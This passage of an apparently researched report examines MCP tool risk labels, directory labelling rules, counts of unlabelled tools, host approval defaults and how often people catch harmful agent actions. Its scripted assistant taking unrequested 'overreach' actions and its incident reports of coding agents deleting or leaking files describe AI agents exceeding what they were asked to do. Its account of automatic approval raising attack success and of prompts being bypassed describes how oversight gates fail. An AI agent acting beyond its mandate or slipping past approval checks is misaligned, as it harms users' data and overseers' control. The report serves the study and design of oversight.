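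The proposal's weakness is that an author in a hurry can write "unsure" everywhere. The host then needs a rule for "unsure", and choosing one is much the same problem as choosing a rule for missing labels. The proposal's benefit depends on how many authors give a definite answer when they have one.

Doshi and colleagues tested the design with Alloy, a language and tool for checking formal models, by searching all sequences of steps up to a fixed length. The search quickly found leaks of private data without the policies. It found none once the policies were added, and harmless sequences could still run. The test did not check whether the tags were accurate, so the result depends on developers labelling correctly. Doshi and colleagues expect that a company can trust the tags on its own tools, but that an open market would need trusted vendors or some form of certification.

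MCP has not adopted required tags. Its interest group on annotations is discussing six proposals for change but, according to the Model Context Protocol project, can only make recommendations. Databricks' *Interface* documents a smaller reform in the company's own software for building agents. One optional label, `effect`, replaces the separate read-only and destructive flags, which could contradict each other. The approval gate stops any tool whose effect is "write", "update" or "destructive".

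### What the OpenAI and Anthropic directories require

A company that runs a directory of tools can require labels without waiting for the protocol to change. OpenAI's *Plugin guidelines*, which cover the directory shared by ChatGPT and Codex, require every tool to have `readOnlyHint`, `destructiveHint` and `openWorldHint` set explicitly to true or false. They do not include the fourth hint, `idempotentHint`, in this requirement. If any of the three required hints is missing, the error `annotations_required` blocks the submission, according to OpenAI's list of submission errors.

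Anthropic's looser rule requires every tool to have a title and whichever hint applies. Its review criteria specify `readOnlyHint: true` for a tool that only reads and `destructiveHint: true` for one that modifies or deletes data. In Claude, read-only tools can then run without a prompt for each call, while destructive tools always prompt. Anthropic also rejects any tool that mixes safe and unsafe web requests, such as a general `api_request` tool that can fetch or delete a record. The developer has to split it into separate tools, as Nuri recommends.

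The two companies define "destructive" differently. OpenAI includes irreversible sends and transactions, so a tool that sends email would normally count as destructive, although under MCP's definition an email arguably only adds something. OpenAI also warns that an action isn't non-destructive just because it can be undone. Anthropic's "modifies or deletes" could include an ordinary edit, and it's unclear whether it covers `helm_install`, since installing an application deletes nothing but does change the cluster. An author who lists one server in both directories may struggle to choose a value that suits both, and a host can't tell from `true` which definition the author used.

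Many developers left the labels out even though the rule required them. According to an older Anthropic FAQ, missing labels were the most common problem with submissions and accounted for 30 per cent of rejections. MCP's cautious defaults had not prevented these omissions, but the directory caught them. The FAQ doesn't record how many of those developers resubmitted with labels.

Checking that a label exists is easier than checking that it is right. OpenAI used to require a written justification for each value but has dropped this. An automated review now flags doubtful labels, and the developer can appeal. In an OpenAI forum thread, *Clarification needed on rejection feedback*, a developer quotes a rejection for labels that did not appear to match a tool's behaviour, so the company has at least sometimes checked more than whether the fields are filled in. Checks can also fail to recognise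 labels that are present. The developer who started the thread *MCP submission blocked* reported that the submission form still required the three hints although the server already set them all.

By default, Anthropic scans a submission automatically and lists it with a "Community" label. Its submission guide mentions human review for only some submissions. Reviewers test each tool of a connector being considered for the higher "Verified" label. For other submissions, the accuracy of the risk labels depends on the developer and an automatic scan.

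Servers also change after listing. According to OpenAI's *Upload and submit your plugin*, the company scans each listed server daily. A new tool stays unavailable until OpenAI approves it. If a scan flags a change to an existing tool, ChatGPT keeps using the previously approved description and labels.

None of this applies outside the directories. Anthropic describes its directory as independent of the open MCP Registry, where anybody can publish a server. Users of both companies' products can also connect to unlisted servers. A directory's labeling requirement therefore reduces the number of calls that rely on the default, but a default is still needed.

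### Android's "exported" declaration

Google made a similar change to Android, its phone operating system. An Android app consists of components, such as screens and background services, and the attribute `android:exported` determines whether other apps can start a component. A component may have an intent filter, which lists the kinds of request it responds to. GitHub's *Implicitly exported Android component* explains that, under the old rule, a component with an intent filter was open to other apps if the developer hadn't set `android:exported`.

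Developers could accidentally expose part of an app this way. Google's *android:exported* adds that the default had changed over time and differed between types of component, so the same omission could have different results on different phones. The exposed app could leak data or let other apps run code inside it.

Google's *Behavior changes* states that an app targeting Android 12 or higher must declare the `android:exported` attribute on every activity, service or broadcast receiver that uses an intent filter, rather than leaving Android to infer the value. If a value is missing, recent versions of Google's development software won't build the app. Older versions will build it, but the phone won't install it. Google recommends `true` for the component that opens when a user taps the app's icon and `false` in most other cases.

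The requirement applies only to apps that target the new version, so Android 12's release didn't break all old apps. MCP could do the same by requiring labels only from servers that use a new revision of the protocol. Without a rule like this, a host that began rejecting unlabelled tools would lose many servers whose developers no longer maintain them.

Android is a weaker precedent for required labels than it first appears. Google required a declaration only where the old default let other apps in. A service without an intent filter still keeps other apps out by default. MCP's defaults are already cautious, so the closest parallel to Android's old open default is a host that runs unlabelled tools without asking the user.

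Android also enforces the `exported` attribute, whereas a risk label doesn't restrict what a tool can do. If a developer wrongly sets `exported` to false, other apps can no longer start the component, and somebody will report the broken feature. A tool that deletes things will still delete them when its developer wrongly sets `readOnlyHint` to true, but with fewer prompts.

Google's own engineers also met such a requirement without making any new decisions. *Add an exported flag in manifest* (Oruganti, 2020) used an automated tool to prepare part of Android's code for the coming rule. The tool found components with intent filters and wrote in the value that the old default would have given them. The change was exempt from the code owners' approval as a "mechanical refactoring". This was a sensible way to avoid breaking anything, and anyone who reads the file can now see the values. But a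 later reader can't tell which components somebody meant to open and which were open only because nobody had thought about them.

### Two counts of labels on registered servers

Whether labels need to be required depends partly on how many tools already have them. Two research projects counted labeled tools in the summer of 2026, starting from the official MCP registry.

In *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains*, Afsar (2026) drew 400 servers at random from 7,258 that run on the user's machine and come from npm, a large public store of JavaScript software. Afsar tried to start each server once, without repairing it or supplying credentials. Of the 400, 195 started, 150 failed to start, 53 needed credentials, and 2 were no longer available.

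The 195 servers offered 2,766 tools, of which 1,626, or 58.8 per cent, had no labels. Of the 194 servers that offered any tools, 72 labelled every tool and 122 labelled none. Some servers outside this sample surely label only some of their tools. An earlier run of the same study found four, but Afsar calculates that such servers probably make up less than 1.53 per cent of the population.

Trofimov and Novikov surveyed remote servers, which run on someone else's machine. They tried to connect to all 9,234 that the registry listed on 27 July and asked each for a list of its tools, without calling any. About half (4,838) returned at least one tool, for a total of 98,291 tools. Trofimov and Novikov recorded labels explicitly set to false separately from missing labels.

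Of these tools, 26.0 per cent had no labels. However, one publisher, Pipeworx, ran 1,274 of the servers and supplied 45.0 per cent of the tools, each with all four hints. Among the other publishers' tools, 47.2 per cent had no labels.

| | Afsar | Trofimov and Novikov | Trofimov and Novikov, without Pipeworx |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type of server | Local, from npm | Remote | Remote |
| Servers offering tools | 194 | 4,838 | 3,564 |
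| Tools | 2,766 | 98,291 | 54,064 |
| Tools with no labels | 58.8% | 26.0% | 47.2% |

The two totals are 32.8 percentage points apart. Pipeworx accounts for 21.2 of those points, since removing it raises the remote figure from 26.0 to 47.2 per cent.

The other 11.6 points may reflect a real difference between local and remote servers. The two directories mainly accept remote servers, so developers of those servers have more reason to add labels. Neither study tested this explanation, and chance could also account for much of the gap. One server in Afsar's sample offered 300 tools, nearly 11 per cent of the total. Because developers label all of a server's tools or none, a different decision by that one developer would have moved the result by almost 11 points.

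Among reachable remote tools, 26.0 per cent lack labels. The figure of 47.2 per cent better reflects how often publishers other than Pipeworx leave labels out. Neither study weighted tools by how often agents call them, so the share of unlabelled tools a user encounters may differ from all three figures. In a separate, hand-picked set of 24 reference and popular servers, Afsar found that 41.5 per cent of the tools on the servers that started had no labels. This suggests that popular servers are somewhat better labelled than a random draw, though the set was small.

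### Sixteen months of cautious defaults

The cautious defaults were added to the specification in March 2025, 16 months before Trofimov and Novikov's count and almost 17 months before Afsar drew the sample. In that time, they had not led to anything close to full labelling.

Old software explains little of this. Under the rules then in use, a host and a server agreed on a version of the protocol when they connected. Of Afsar's 195 servers, 194 agreed on a version that includes the hints, and the other fell back to the original version of November 2024.

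It is harder to conclude that the defaults failed, because they were supposed to work by making unlabelled tools inconvenient, and most of the hosts and SDKs that Yao and colleagues traced never did this. A developer whose users mostly ran those programs would have seen little change after adding a label.

No study shows how many tools would have labels if MCP had assumed that unlabelled tools were safe, or had set no default. The counts are compatible with the incentive argument, which predicts fewer labels under a permissive default, but also with tool authors ignoring the default. They do show that MCP's strict default did not lead nearly everyone to label their tools within a year and a half.

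Afsar's data give one reason to think developers would supply labels if required to. MCP requires each tool to describe its arguments in a standard format, and Afsar found that all 2,766 descriptions were valid, even though the same developers had left most of their tools without the optional labels.

The comparison somewhat overstates the effect of requiring a label. Libraries often generate the description of the arguments from the code, but no library can reliably tell from a function's arguments whether it deletes anything. A badly formed description may also stop a tool from working, while a missing label doesn't. Still, if the software refused to publish tools without labels, nearly every published tool would probably have them, though the labels might not be good.

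### Labels that come from a template

The publisher Pipeworx is the clearest reason to doubt that developers supply good labels. The most common combination of hints in Trofimov and Novikov's data was read-only, non-destructive, idempotent and open-world. It appeared on 39.9 per cent of all tools but only 7.3 per cent of those from other publishers, so about four in five Pipeworx tools must have had it. Trofimov and Novikov call the combination the publisher's template.

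If a company publishes thousands of tools that look things up on the web, a template with the same four values may be right for nearly all of them. Trofimov and Novikov conclude that a filled field is weak evidence that somebody chose the value, but they make no claim about what any tool's author intended.

The source code of ToolUniverse, a library from a Harvard laboratory, shows how a template can work. It starts every tool as "read-only, not destructive", with a comment explaining that most of its tools are read-only database queries. It then applies exceptions in order of priority:

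1. A value that the tool's author set takes precedence over everything else.
2. If there is none, the library looks for a value for the tool's category.
3. If the category has none, it looks for a value for the tool's type.
4. If none of these exists, the tool keeps the preset.

The library labels tools read-only by default, except for running Python code, which it labels destructive, and tools composed of other tools, which it labels as writing but not destructive. A database query therefore gets the right label without any work by its author. But if a contributor adds a tool that deletes old records, puts it in a new category and forgets to set the hints, the library labels that tool read-only too. Under MCP's rules, a host should treat the same tool as destructive if it has no label.

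This is a fail-open default that the library applies before the host sees the tool, so a strict rule for missing labels can't help. The tool would also pass OpenAI's check for `readOnlyHint` and `destructiveHint`, unless the automated review flagged the label as wrong.

Other developers fill in the fields too cautiously. Excel MCP Server's *Claude MCPB Submission Guide*, the project's notes for applying to Anthropic's directory, lists all 22 of its tools with `destructiveHint` set to true. If Claude prompts for every destructive tool, the user of this server gets a prompt for every call, just as under a worst-case default. Because the labels are all the same, they don't help tell the tools apart. This mistake is still safer than ToolUniverse's would be.

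Some libraries, including the official Go library and mcp-go, fill in hints without the author knowing. If hints were required, these libraries would help careless authors pass the check. Library developers would also have good reason to add more such presets, since their users would complain about rejected submissions.

Even so, labels in general carry some meaning. Trofimov and Novikov found that 76.7 per cent of servers with several tools and at least one hint set used more than one combination of values. On a typical server that sent hints, the most common combination covered 79.4 per cent of the tools, so roughly a fifth had a different one. That is consistent with a server that has mostly lookup tools and a few that write, with labels that distinguish the two.

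`destructiveHint` is less useful than its frequency suggests. It was set on 65.8 per cent of all tools, but most of these (52.8 per cent of all tools) also had `readOnlyHint` set to true, so `destructiveHint` added nothing. Only 12.9 per cent of all tools had a `destructiveHint` that applied, and 3.1 per cent, or about 3,000 tools, were marked as destructive. Without Pipeworx, these last two figures are similar, at 11.7 and 3.2 per cent.

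A read-only tool doesn't need a `destructiveHint`, so the 12.9 per cent figure doesn't measure how many developers labelled their tools properly. To count the tools that should have the hint but lack it, a researcher would need to know which unlabelled tools write data, and nobody knows that because the labels are missing. Neither count shows how many of the tools labelled safe are in fact harmful, which a researcher could find out only by examining their code.

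Requiring labels is therefore most useful when the labels are checked. A directory could run a tool labelled read-only against a test account and see whether anything changed, or compare the tool's code with its label, as Shi and colleagues compared code with descriptions. It could also ask the developer who gave 22 tools identical labels whether all of them really delete or overwrite something. Accepting "unsure" as an answer would also help, because developers who hadn't checked could meet the requirement without inventing an answer, and the host could identify which tools still needed a prompt.

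## What stricter defaults would prevent and what they would cost

Even if a directory checks every label, hosts still encounter unlabelled tools from elsewhere. Whether a host should treat those tools as dangerous depends partly on how many harmful calls, and how many harmless ones, a strict rule would send to a person. Earlier studies had measured either servers or hosts. In November 2026, Yao and colleagues measured both and worked out what would happen if each destructive tool in their sample were used with each host.

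### Finding 269 destructive tools

Yao and colleagues used the official MCP registry to find 29,242 GitHub repositories. They kept the 17,554 that were public, original, still active and written in Python, TypeScript or JavaScript, then selected the 200 with the most stars and 800 at random from the rest. A search program found 16,711 tools in these 1,000 repositories and flagged 1,995 as possibly destructive. Typical reasons were a verb such as "delete" or "send" in the tool's name, a destructive label, or a description warning that the action was permanent.

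The researchers drew 366 of the flagged tools for closer reading. Two language models from different companies separately read each tool's code, and a third model settled their disagreements. A tool counted as destructive if some call to it could irreversibly delete or overwrite data, send messages, move money or run arbitrary commands. The models classified 269 tools as destructive. The search program had flagged the other 97 by mistake.

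Two people then labelled 60 of the tools without seeing the models' answers. They were sure about 56 and agreed with the models on 51 of those. In the other five, the models had labelled the action destructive, but the people considered it reversible or harmless, such as renaming a project. Yao and colleagues estimate that about 12 per cent of the tools they counted as destructive may also be reversible or harmless.

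An estimated 90 per cent of destructive tools have no confirmation step on the server (95 per cent confidence interval, 82 to 95). About 70 per cent have neither a confirmation step nor a destructive label, and 20 per cent have only the label. Most of the other 10 per cent accept a confirmation that the model can supply. Only 0.5 per cent of all destructive tools require a person's answer before they run, so in nearly every case a person sees the call only if the host prompts them.

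### What 41 hosts do when nobody has changed the settings

The 41 hosts are popular open-source projects: 25 applications that people use directly and 16 SDKs. An AI coding agent traced the code that handles an ordinary MCP call in a fresh installation of each one. A second agent, from another company, traced 20 of them and reached the same result every time.

| Default for an ordinary MCP call | Applications | SDKs | All hosts |
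|---|---|---|---|
| Asks a person | 7 | 0 | 7 |
| Decides from the tool's labels | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| A language model decides | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| No approval step | 16 | 16 | 32 |

The seven that ask the user for approval are VS Code, Gemini CLI, Zed, Crush, Continue, Jan and Kimi Code CLI. Codex CLI uses labels to decide whether to ask, under the stricter rule it adopted in 2026. Qwen Code began as a copy of Gemini CLI, but its developers replaced the approval prompt with a language model that judges each call.

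The products' documentation supports several of these findings. According to Visual Studio Code's *Manage approvals and permissions*, the default level is "manual", which requires confirmation for any action the user's settings don't approve automatically. The default mode in goose lets the agent delete files and use extensions without approval. According to Cline's *Permission Handling*, a tool that the developer hasn't listed in a policy is enabled and runs without approval, which is a fail-open default much like GitLab's.

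Some of the 32 hosts without an approval step do check for particular dangers. LobeHub, a chat application, prompts the user about blacklisted shell commands and paths to credential files, but it would still run `helm_uninstall` from a user-added server without a prompt.

Changing the MCP specification's default for a missing label would have very little effect unless hosts changed too, because a destructive label changed nothing in 39 of the 41 hosts. The default matters in Codex CLI and, to a lesser extent, in VS Code, which skips the prompt for tools labelled read-only.

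### Two other counts of approval steps

*An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications* (Majeed, Mahmoud and Nadi, 2026) examined a much larger group of 1,723 open-source applications on GitHub. A language model read selected files from each application and looked for a step that holds a tool call until a person approves it. It found such a step in 638 (37.2 per cent) of the 1,714 applications it could classify.

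That is close to the share among Yao and colleagues' 25 applications, 8 of which (32 per cent) pause calls for a person's approval by default. But Majeed and colleagues recorded whether the code contains an approval step, which may not be switched on. For example, goose has a manual mode that asks about every tool, but it isn't the default for new users. The two studies also differ on the desktop application 5ire, which Majeed and colleagues describe as asking for confirmation before each tool call, while Yao and colleagues found no approval step in its default path. The two teams may have read different versions, or the step may be off in a new installation.

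Majeed and colleagues also found that 77.2 per cent of applications let users enable or disable particular servers or tools in advance. The figure for approval steps therefore understates how much control users have, since someone who has disabled a deletion tool doesn't need a prompt about it. In 20.0 per cent of applications, users had neither an approval step nor this setting.

Coding agents look more cautious in a third count. Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *HarnessSecurity-Bench*, assessed 40 of them and confirmed that 30 have a mode that skips some or all confirmations. In 26 of the 30, the user has to turn that mode on. This is compatible with the finding that most applications never ask, because the two studies differed in scope. Zhu and colleagues considered confirmations of every kind, including those for shell commands and file edits, while Yao and colleagues looked only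 at ordinary MCP calls, and included chat programs and workflow tools. A coding agent can ask before it runs `rm` in a terminal and still pass an MCP deletion straight to the server. In Zhu and colleagues' tests, where a second model answered the permission requests, turning on automatic approval raised the success rate of attacks from 29.2 to 95.6 per cent.

### Pairing every tool with every host

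Yao and colleagues paired each of the 269 destructive tools with each of the 25 host applications, giving 6,725 pairs. For each pair, they asked whether a person would have to approve the call under default settings, either because the host prompts for approval or because the server requests it and the host can relay the request. They weighted the tools so that the sample would represent the wider set of repositories.

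In 60.7 per cent of the pairs, the call would run without approval. The host's default accounts for almost all of this, since 16 of the 25 applications (64 per cent) have no approval step. The planted deletions described earlier also went through SDKs with no approval step.

They then calculated how the result would change under three different defaults. The last column covers the 97 tools that looked dangerous but weren't.

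| Default, for the 25 applications | Destructive pairs that run unapproved | Destructive pairs the server refuses | Harmless pairs where a person is asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| As found | 60.7% | 0.7% | 32.5% |
| Every host relays servers' questions | 56.7% | 0.0% | 35.2% |
| Every host asks unless a label marks the tool as safe | 5.4% | 0.7% | 82.6% |
| Every destructive tool refuses unless a person answers the server | 0.0% | 71.0% | 32.5% |

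Relaying servers' questions would achieve little because so few servers send any. If every destructive tool refused to run without an answer, all unapproved calls would be stopped, but most hosts can't relay the question, so 71.0 per cent of the pairs would end in a refusal. This calculation exempts tools that already reach a person another way, such as through an approval web page. In 14.4 per cent of the pairs across all 41 hosts, the server would needlessly refuse a call that a person had just approved in the host, because the server can't detect that approval. Yao and colleagues suggest that MCP let a host declare that it obtains human approval, so that servers would refuse only when nobody had been asked.

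The third row is the worst-case default. "Safe" means that a label marks the tool as read-only or non-destructive. A host following this rule would ask before running `helm_uninstall` with or without its labels, run a correctly labelled `helm_install` without asking, and ask before running `helm_list` only if its labels were missing. The rule would cut the unapproved share by about nine-tenths.

The starting figure of 60.7 per cent is less robust than the 5.4 per cent. Each host counts equally, however many users it has, and each pair counts equally, however often agents call the tool. The starting figure therefore depends largely on which hosts are included. Adding seven closed-source applications, including Claude Code and Cursor, lowers it to 47.5 per cent, about what it would be if all seven had a person approve every destructive call. Under the strict rule every host behaves the same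 way, so the remaining share depends only on the tools and their labels, and is 5.4 per cent both for the seven applications and for all 41 hosts.

Defaults also change quickly, and Yao and colleagues coded the closed-source applications from documentation. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), an automated check is replacing prompts by default in Claude Code for most paid plans, and Anthropic announced in October that most of its other Claude apps would follow. As more hosts let a model approve calls, people review fewer of them, even if the model blocks many of the harmful ones.

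### The destructive tools that would still run

The remaining 5.4 per cent are destructive tools that are labelled read-only or non-destructive and whose servers don't request confirmation either. A default for missing labels doesn't apply to them.

Some of these labels are presumably mistakes, but others may follow MCP's narrower definition of "destructive". Yao and colleagues count sending a message as destructive, while an honest author following MCP could set `destructiveHint` to false on a tool that sends email. The human check also suggests that the models sometimes classified a harmless tool as destructive, in which case the author's label was right.

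A host could shrink this group by skipping the prompt only for tools labelled read-only, as Codex does in its `writes` mode. It would then prompt before running a deletion tool with `destructiveHint` wrongly set to false. It would also bring back prompts for correctly labelled additive tools such as `helm_install`, and a deletion tool wrongly labelled read-only would still run without a prompt.

The 5.4 per cent is also too low for destructive tools as a whole, because the search program failed to flag most of them. Yao and colleagues checked the program by having both models list every tool in 40 of the repositories. The full list contained 1,519 tools, including 319 destructive ones. The program had flagged only 54 of these. It had found another 134 without flagging them and had not found the other 131, often because a framework generated them from a table or registered them in an unusual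 way.

Some of the unflagged tools are labelled safe, so they too would run without a prompt under the strict rule. Including them raises the share of unapproved pairs to at least 10.6 per cent, a figure that Yao and colleagues give only for all 41 hosts. They had no record of the labels on the 131 overlooked tools and assumed there were none, in which case a strict host would ask about all of these tools. If some are labelled safe, the true share is higher.

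The fair comparison for 10.6 per cent is 77.3 per cent, the current figure for the same tools and hosts. So even with the missed tools included, the strict rule could reduce the unapproved share by as much as six-sevenths.

### How many more prompts

Under stricter defaults, the share of pairs in which the user is prompted would rise from 32.5 to 82.6 per cent for harmless tools that look dangerous. Only about one in six of these tools has a label that would prevent the prompt.

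A worst-case default for missing labels would increase prompts only for people whose hosts now rarely ask for approval. Gemini CLI and Zed already prompt for ordinary MCP calls whatever their labels, which is stricter, so their users would see fewer prompts under this default. They would also lose some protection, because a deletion tool falsely labeled safe would run without approval.

The 82.6 per cent doesn't measure the share of all harmless calls that would need a prompt, because the search program skipped most tools whose names begin with a verb such as "get" or "list". The 97 tools therefore include few ordinary lookups, which are likely to be the calls an agent makes most often.

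Counts of labels give a better idea of the cost for ordinary tools. A strict host would ask about every tool without labels, which in Afsar's random sample of local servers means at least 58.8 per cent of tools. For remote servers, the figures from Trofimov and Novikov allow a rough upper and lower limit:

- **At least 29 per cent of remote tools would prompt.** This adds the 26.0 per cent with no labels to the 3.1 per cent marked as destructive.
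- **At most 37 per cent would prompt.** At least 52.8 per cent are marked read-only, and another 9.8 per cent write but are marked non-destructive, so these would run.

Without Pipeworx, the lower limit rises to about 50 per cent and the upper limit to about 66 per cent. The limits differ because some tools have labels but no `destructiveHint`, and these would trigger a prompt unless they were marked read-only.

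Few users' experience would match these averages, because developers tend to label all of a server's tools or none. In the earlier example of 50 calls, a user would see one prompt if the tools were labeled and 50 if they were not.

Docker's *Permissions* describes agent software that already works much like this. The software, which isn't among the 41 hosts, runs read-only tools by default and asks about everything else unless the user has written a rule. It also sorts each call into "safe", "destructive" or "unknown", as defenders of a separate unknown value recommend. Yet all four safety modes treat unknown and destructive calls the same way. The strict and balanced modes ask about both, the restricted mode refuses both, and the autonomous mode runs both. The separate category could help someone reviewing the tools, but it doesn't reduce the number of prompts under these modes.

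A user who finds the prompts too frequent can usually turn them off. For *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) collected 290 public reports of coding agents that damaged or leaked files, or had flaws that could let them do so. Automatic approval contributed to 80 of the cases. Zhong and colleagues write that users had accepted the risk because the alternative was answering hundreds of prompts per session. Public reports overrepresent dramatic failures and don't show how many people leave the prompts on, but these are evidence that a strict default can lead users to remove the gate entirely. The pairing study leaves out that possibility because it assumes that nobody changes the settings.

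### From prompts to prevented harm

Yao and colleagues count a pair as approved if a person has to answer, whether or not that person reads the question. The fall from 60.7 to 5.4 per cent is therefore in calls that nobody has the chance to stop. The harm prevented also depends on c, the chance that a person asked about a harmful call catches it.

If a model made one unwanted call in each pair, a person would be asked in about 35 per cent of the pairs with the 25 applications at present, and in about 94 per cent under the strict rule. The table shows how many of the unwanted calls would run, excluding any that Qwen Code's model currently lets through.

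| Chance that a person catches the call | Unwanted calls that run now | Under the strict rule |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 61% | 5% |
| 70% | 71% | 34% |
| 10% | 92% | 90% |

If users catch 70 per cent of harmful calls when prompted, the strict rule would roughly halve the number of harmful calls that run. If they catch 10 per cent, it would stop only about 2 more of every 100 harmful calls, and users of the 16 applications that now show no prompts would still have to answer all the additional ones.

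## Whether people catch harmful actions when asked about most of them

Two experiments published in August 2026 measured something close to c, the chance that a person catches a harmful call. When Yan had people approve every action, they refused about 60 per cent of the requests that went beyond their instructions. When Anthropic inserted a dangerous command into a coding session, people refused it about 14 per cent of the time. Critics of strict defaults often argue that c falls towards zero when people see a prompt for nearly every call, because they stop reading the prompts.

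### Yan's simulated day

Yan, who also built a mapper for unlabelled tools, ran a study with 113 people who didn't work in software. Each supervised a scripted assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions, which covered email, a trip to the airport and tidying up afterwards. The day's tasks required 11 of these actions. The other seven were "overreach", meaning the user had never requested them. For example, the assistant tried to read private messages, buy a $25 lounge pass and permanently delete an old work timesheet.

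The study compared three designs:

- 34 people approved or denied every action.
- 44 people worked with an automated reviewer, a model that let 8 actions run and sent the other 10 to the person, including all seven cases of overreach.
- 35 people set standing rules in advance. They chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information.

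| | Approve every action | Automated review | Standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Overreach approved when a prompt appeared | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| Total time per person, including writing rules | 142 s | 120 s | 129 s |

After adjustment, standing rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than approving every action (95 per cent confidence interval, 8.1 to 32.1). They also blocked less than automated review, but that difference was not reliable once Yan corrected for multiple comparisons.

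The rules had little effect because participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140. They chose "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. Of the 245 overreach actions in this group, "never" rules blocked 31 and "allow" rules let 15 run. Participants were asked about the other 199 and approved 133, so they had personally approved 133 of the 148 overreach actions that ran. A "never" rule for reading private information would have blocked nothing useful, since both actions in that category were overreach, but 23 of the 35 participants chose "ask" for it.

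It isn't clear why people with standing rules approved more of the same actions. The gap is partly explained by people who had chosen "never", because they saw no prompt and so some of the most cautious answers were left out. But if the 31 actions their rules blocked are counted as refusals, the approval rate is still 58 per cent, compared with 40 per cent for people who were asked to approve every action. The designs also differed in the timing and number of prompts, so Yan doesn't attribute the gap to any one feature. Yan assigned the last recruits only to standing rules, but the gap was slightly larger, at 25.0 points, among earlier recruits.

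### What the study implies for a default

In Yan's study, people who approved every action saw the most prompts and also blocked the most overreach, about 6 percentage points more than people with automated review and about 20 points more than people with standing rules. This is evidence against the idea that fewer prompts make people more careful. Approving every action took less than two and a half minutes.

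However, 7 of those 18 prompts were for overreach, so participants had good reason to read each one. In ordinary use, a person might see thousands of harmless requests before a harmful one, and a session of 18 prompts can't show how that person would respond after weeks of use.

The study also didn't compare defaults for missing labels. The closest it came was with five actions that fit none of the four categories. Under standing rules, these ran automatically, as they would under a fail-open default. This did no damage because Yan's script put every overreach action in a category. If one of the five had been a deletion, it would have run automatically too.

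Overreach isn't always harmful, either. One of the seven actions was calling the airport to confirm a flight, and 30 of the 34 people asked to approve every action allowed it, perhaps because they thought it was a good idea. Excluding that action, they refused 68 per cent of overreach. This is close to the 70 per cent catch rate used earlier to illustrate the error-cost formula, though the participants had no money or data of their own at risk.

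### Habituation to browser warnings

Evidence about longer use comes first from web browsers. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) recorded more than 25 million security warnings in Chrome and Firefox. Users clicked through about a tenth of Firefox's malware and phishing warnings and about a quarter of Chrome's. When the browser couldn't verify a site's identity, they clicked through a third of the warnings in Firefox and 70.2 per cent in Chrome.

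Malware and phishing warnings were almost never wrong, but identity warnings often came from badly configured servers. Chrome also showed its identity warning again at every visit, while Firefox by default remembered a user's decision to proceed. Akhawe and Felt suspected that this repetition made Chrome users less attentive, but they hadn't measured how often people returned to the same site.

Akhawe and Felt did find that people dismissed common warnings faster. The most frequent identity error accounted for 56 per cent of Chrome's identity warnings. Users clicked through 82 per cent of these, about half of them within 1.7 seconds. Expired certificates accounted for 18 per cent of warnings, and users clicked through 57 per cent, half within 2.7 seconds. Akhawe and Felt interpret the difference in speed as fatigue, although an expired certificate may also be more surprising because the site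 used to work.

Like Chrome's identity warnings, the prompts produced by a worst-case default for missing labels are frequent and usually false alarms. People who get used to them may also pay less attention to other prompts. *The Fog of Warnings* (2025) reports three experiments, two in the field and one with brain imaging, in which people who had grown used to routine notifications also paid less attention to similar-looking security warnings, even ones they had never seen before. Making the warnings look different from the notifications, or require a different response, reduced the problem.

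If a host shows the same dialog for every call, 49 prompts about lookups could therefore make people pay less attention to the one about `helm_uninstall`. A host can reserve a distinctive dialog for tools whose authors marked them destructive, but only if it keeps missing labels separate from declared ones instead of filling in "destructive" for every unlabelled tool.

### Approval rates in coding agents

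Users of Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, approve 93 per cent of its requests, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. By August 2026 Anthropic was reporting 97 per cent. The company takes this as a sign that many users approve requests without reading them.

The approval rate alone is poor evidence of that. OpenAI's automated reviewer for Codex doesn't get tired, and it approves an even larger share of requests. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI. The sandbox handled 9,280 of them, and the reviewer approved 713 of the other 720, or 99 per cent. If 1 request in 10,000 is harmful, even a person who judges every request correctly will approve 99.99 per cent of them.

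Anthropic points out that the same users reject 39 per cent of the plans Claude Code proposes, which shows that they read some of what they are asked to approve. But a developer may reject a plan because they prefer a different approach, and there is much less to disagree with in a request to list the files in a folder.

Developers' own accounts are more direct evidence of inattention. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 users of coding agents, and 64 per cent said they often approved at least one type of action without close review. By type of action, the share was highest for access to the internet, outside APIs and connected tools (36 per cent), which would include most MCP calls, and lowest for reading secrets and other sensitive files (21 per cent).

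Knowing about the risks didn't seem to make developers more careful. Among those who had heard of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70 per cent often approved something without close review, compared with 43 per cent of those who hadn't. The difference remained after Wu and colleagues controlled for how often and how long people had used agents.

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, found a similar mix of care and habit among 107 software practitioners. About 48 per cent said they read requests carefully, 21 per cent approved by default, and 34 per cent had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something". Yet 77 per cent said they looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges.

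If that is accurate, c is higher for an obvious deletion than for prompts in general. But the prompt may not make the deletion obvious. In 31 of the 290 incident reports that Zhong and colleagues collected, a prompt didn't show the user what they were approving. For example, a request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it runs whatever the script contains.

Many users remove some or all of the permission prompts. According to Anthropic, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks bypassed, and nearly half of active users have written a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt. Many of these rules cover any command that starts with `python`. Trębacz and colleagues found the same kind of rule among a sizeable minority of OpenAI's staff. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist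 anywhere else*, which reports on Anthropic's data, new users approve everything automatically in about 20 per cent of sessions, and experienced users give the agent more freedom.

Turning prompts off weakens a strict default more than careless clicking does, because a person who clicks through 49 prompts still has some chance of noticing the fiftieth. With prompts off, that person has no chance to catch a harmful action, even if the tool's author correctly labelled the tool destructive.

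### A dangerous command among routine ones

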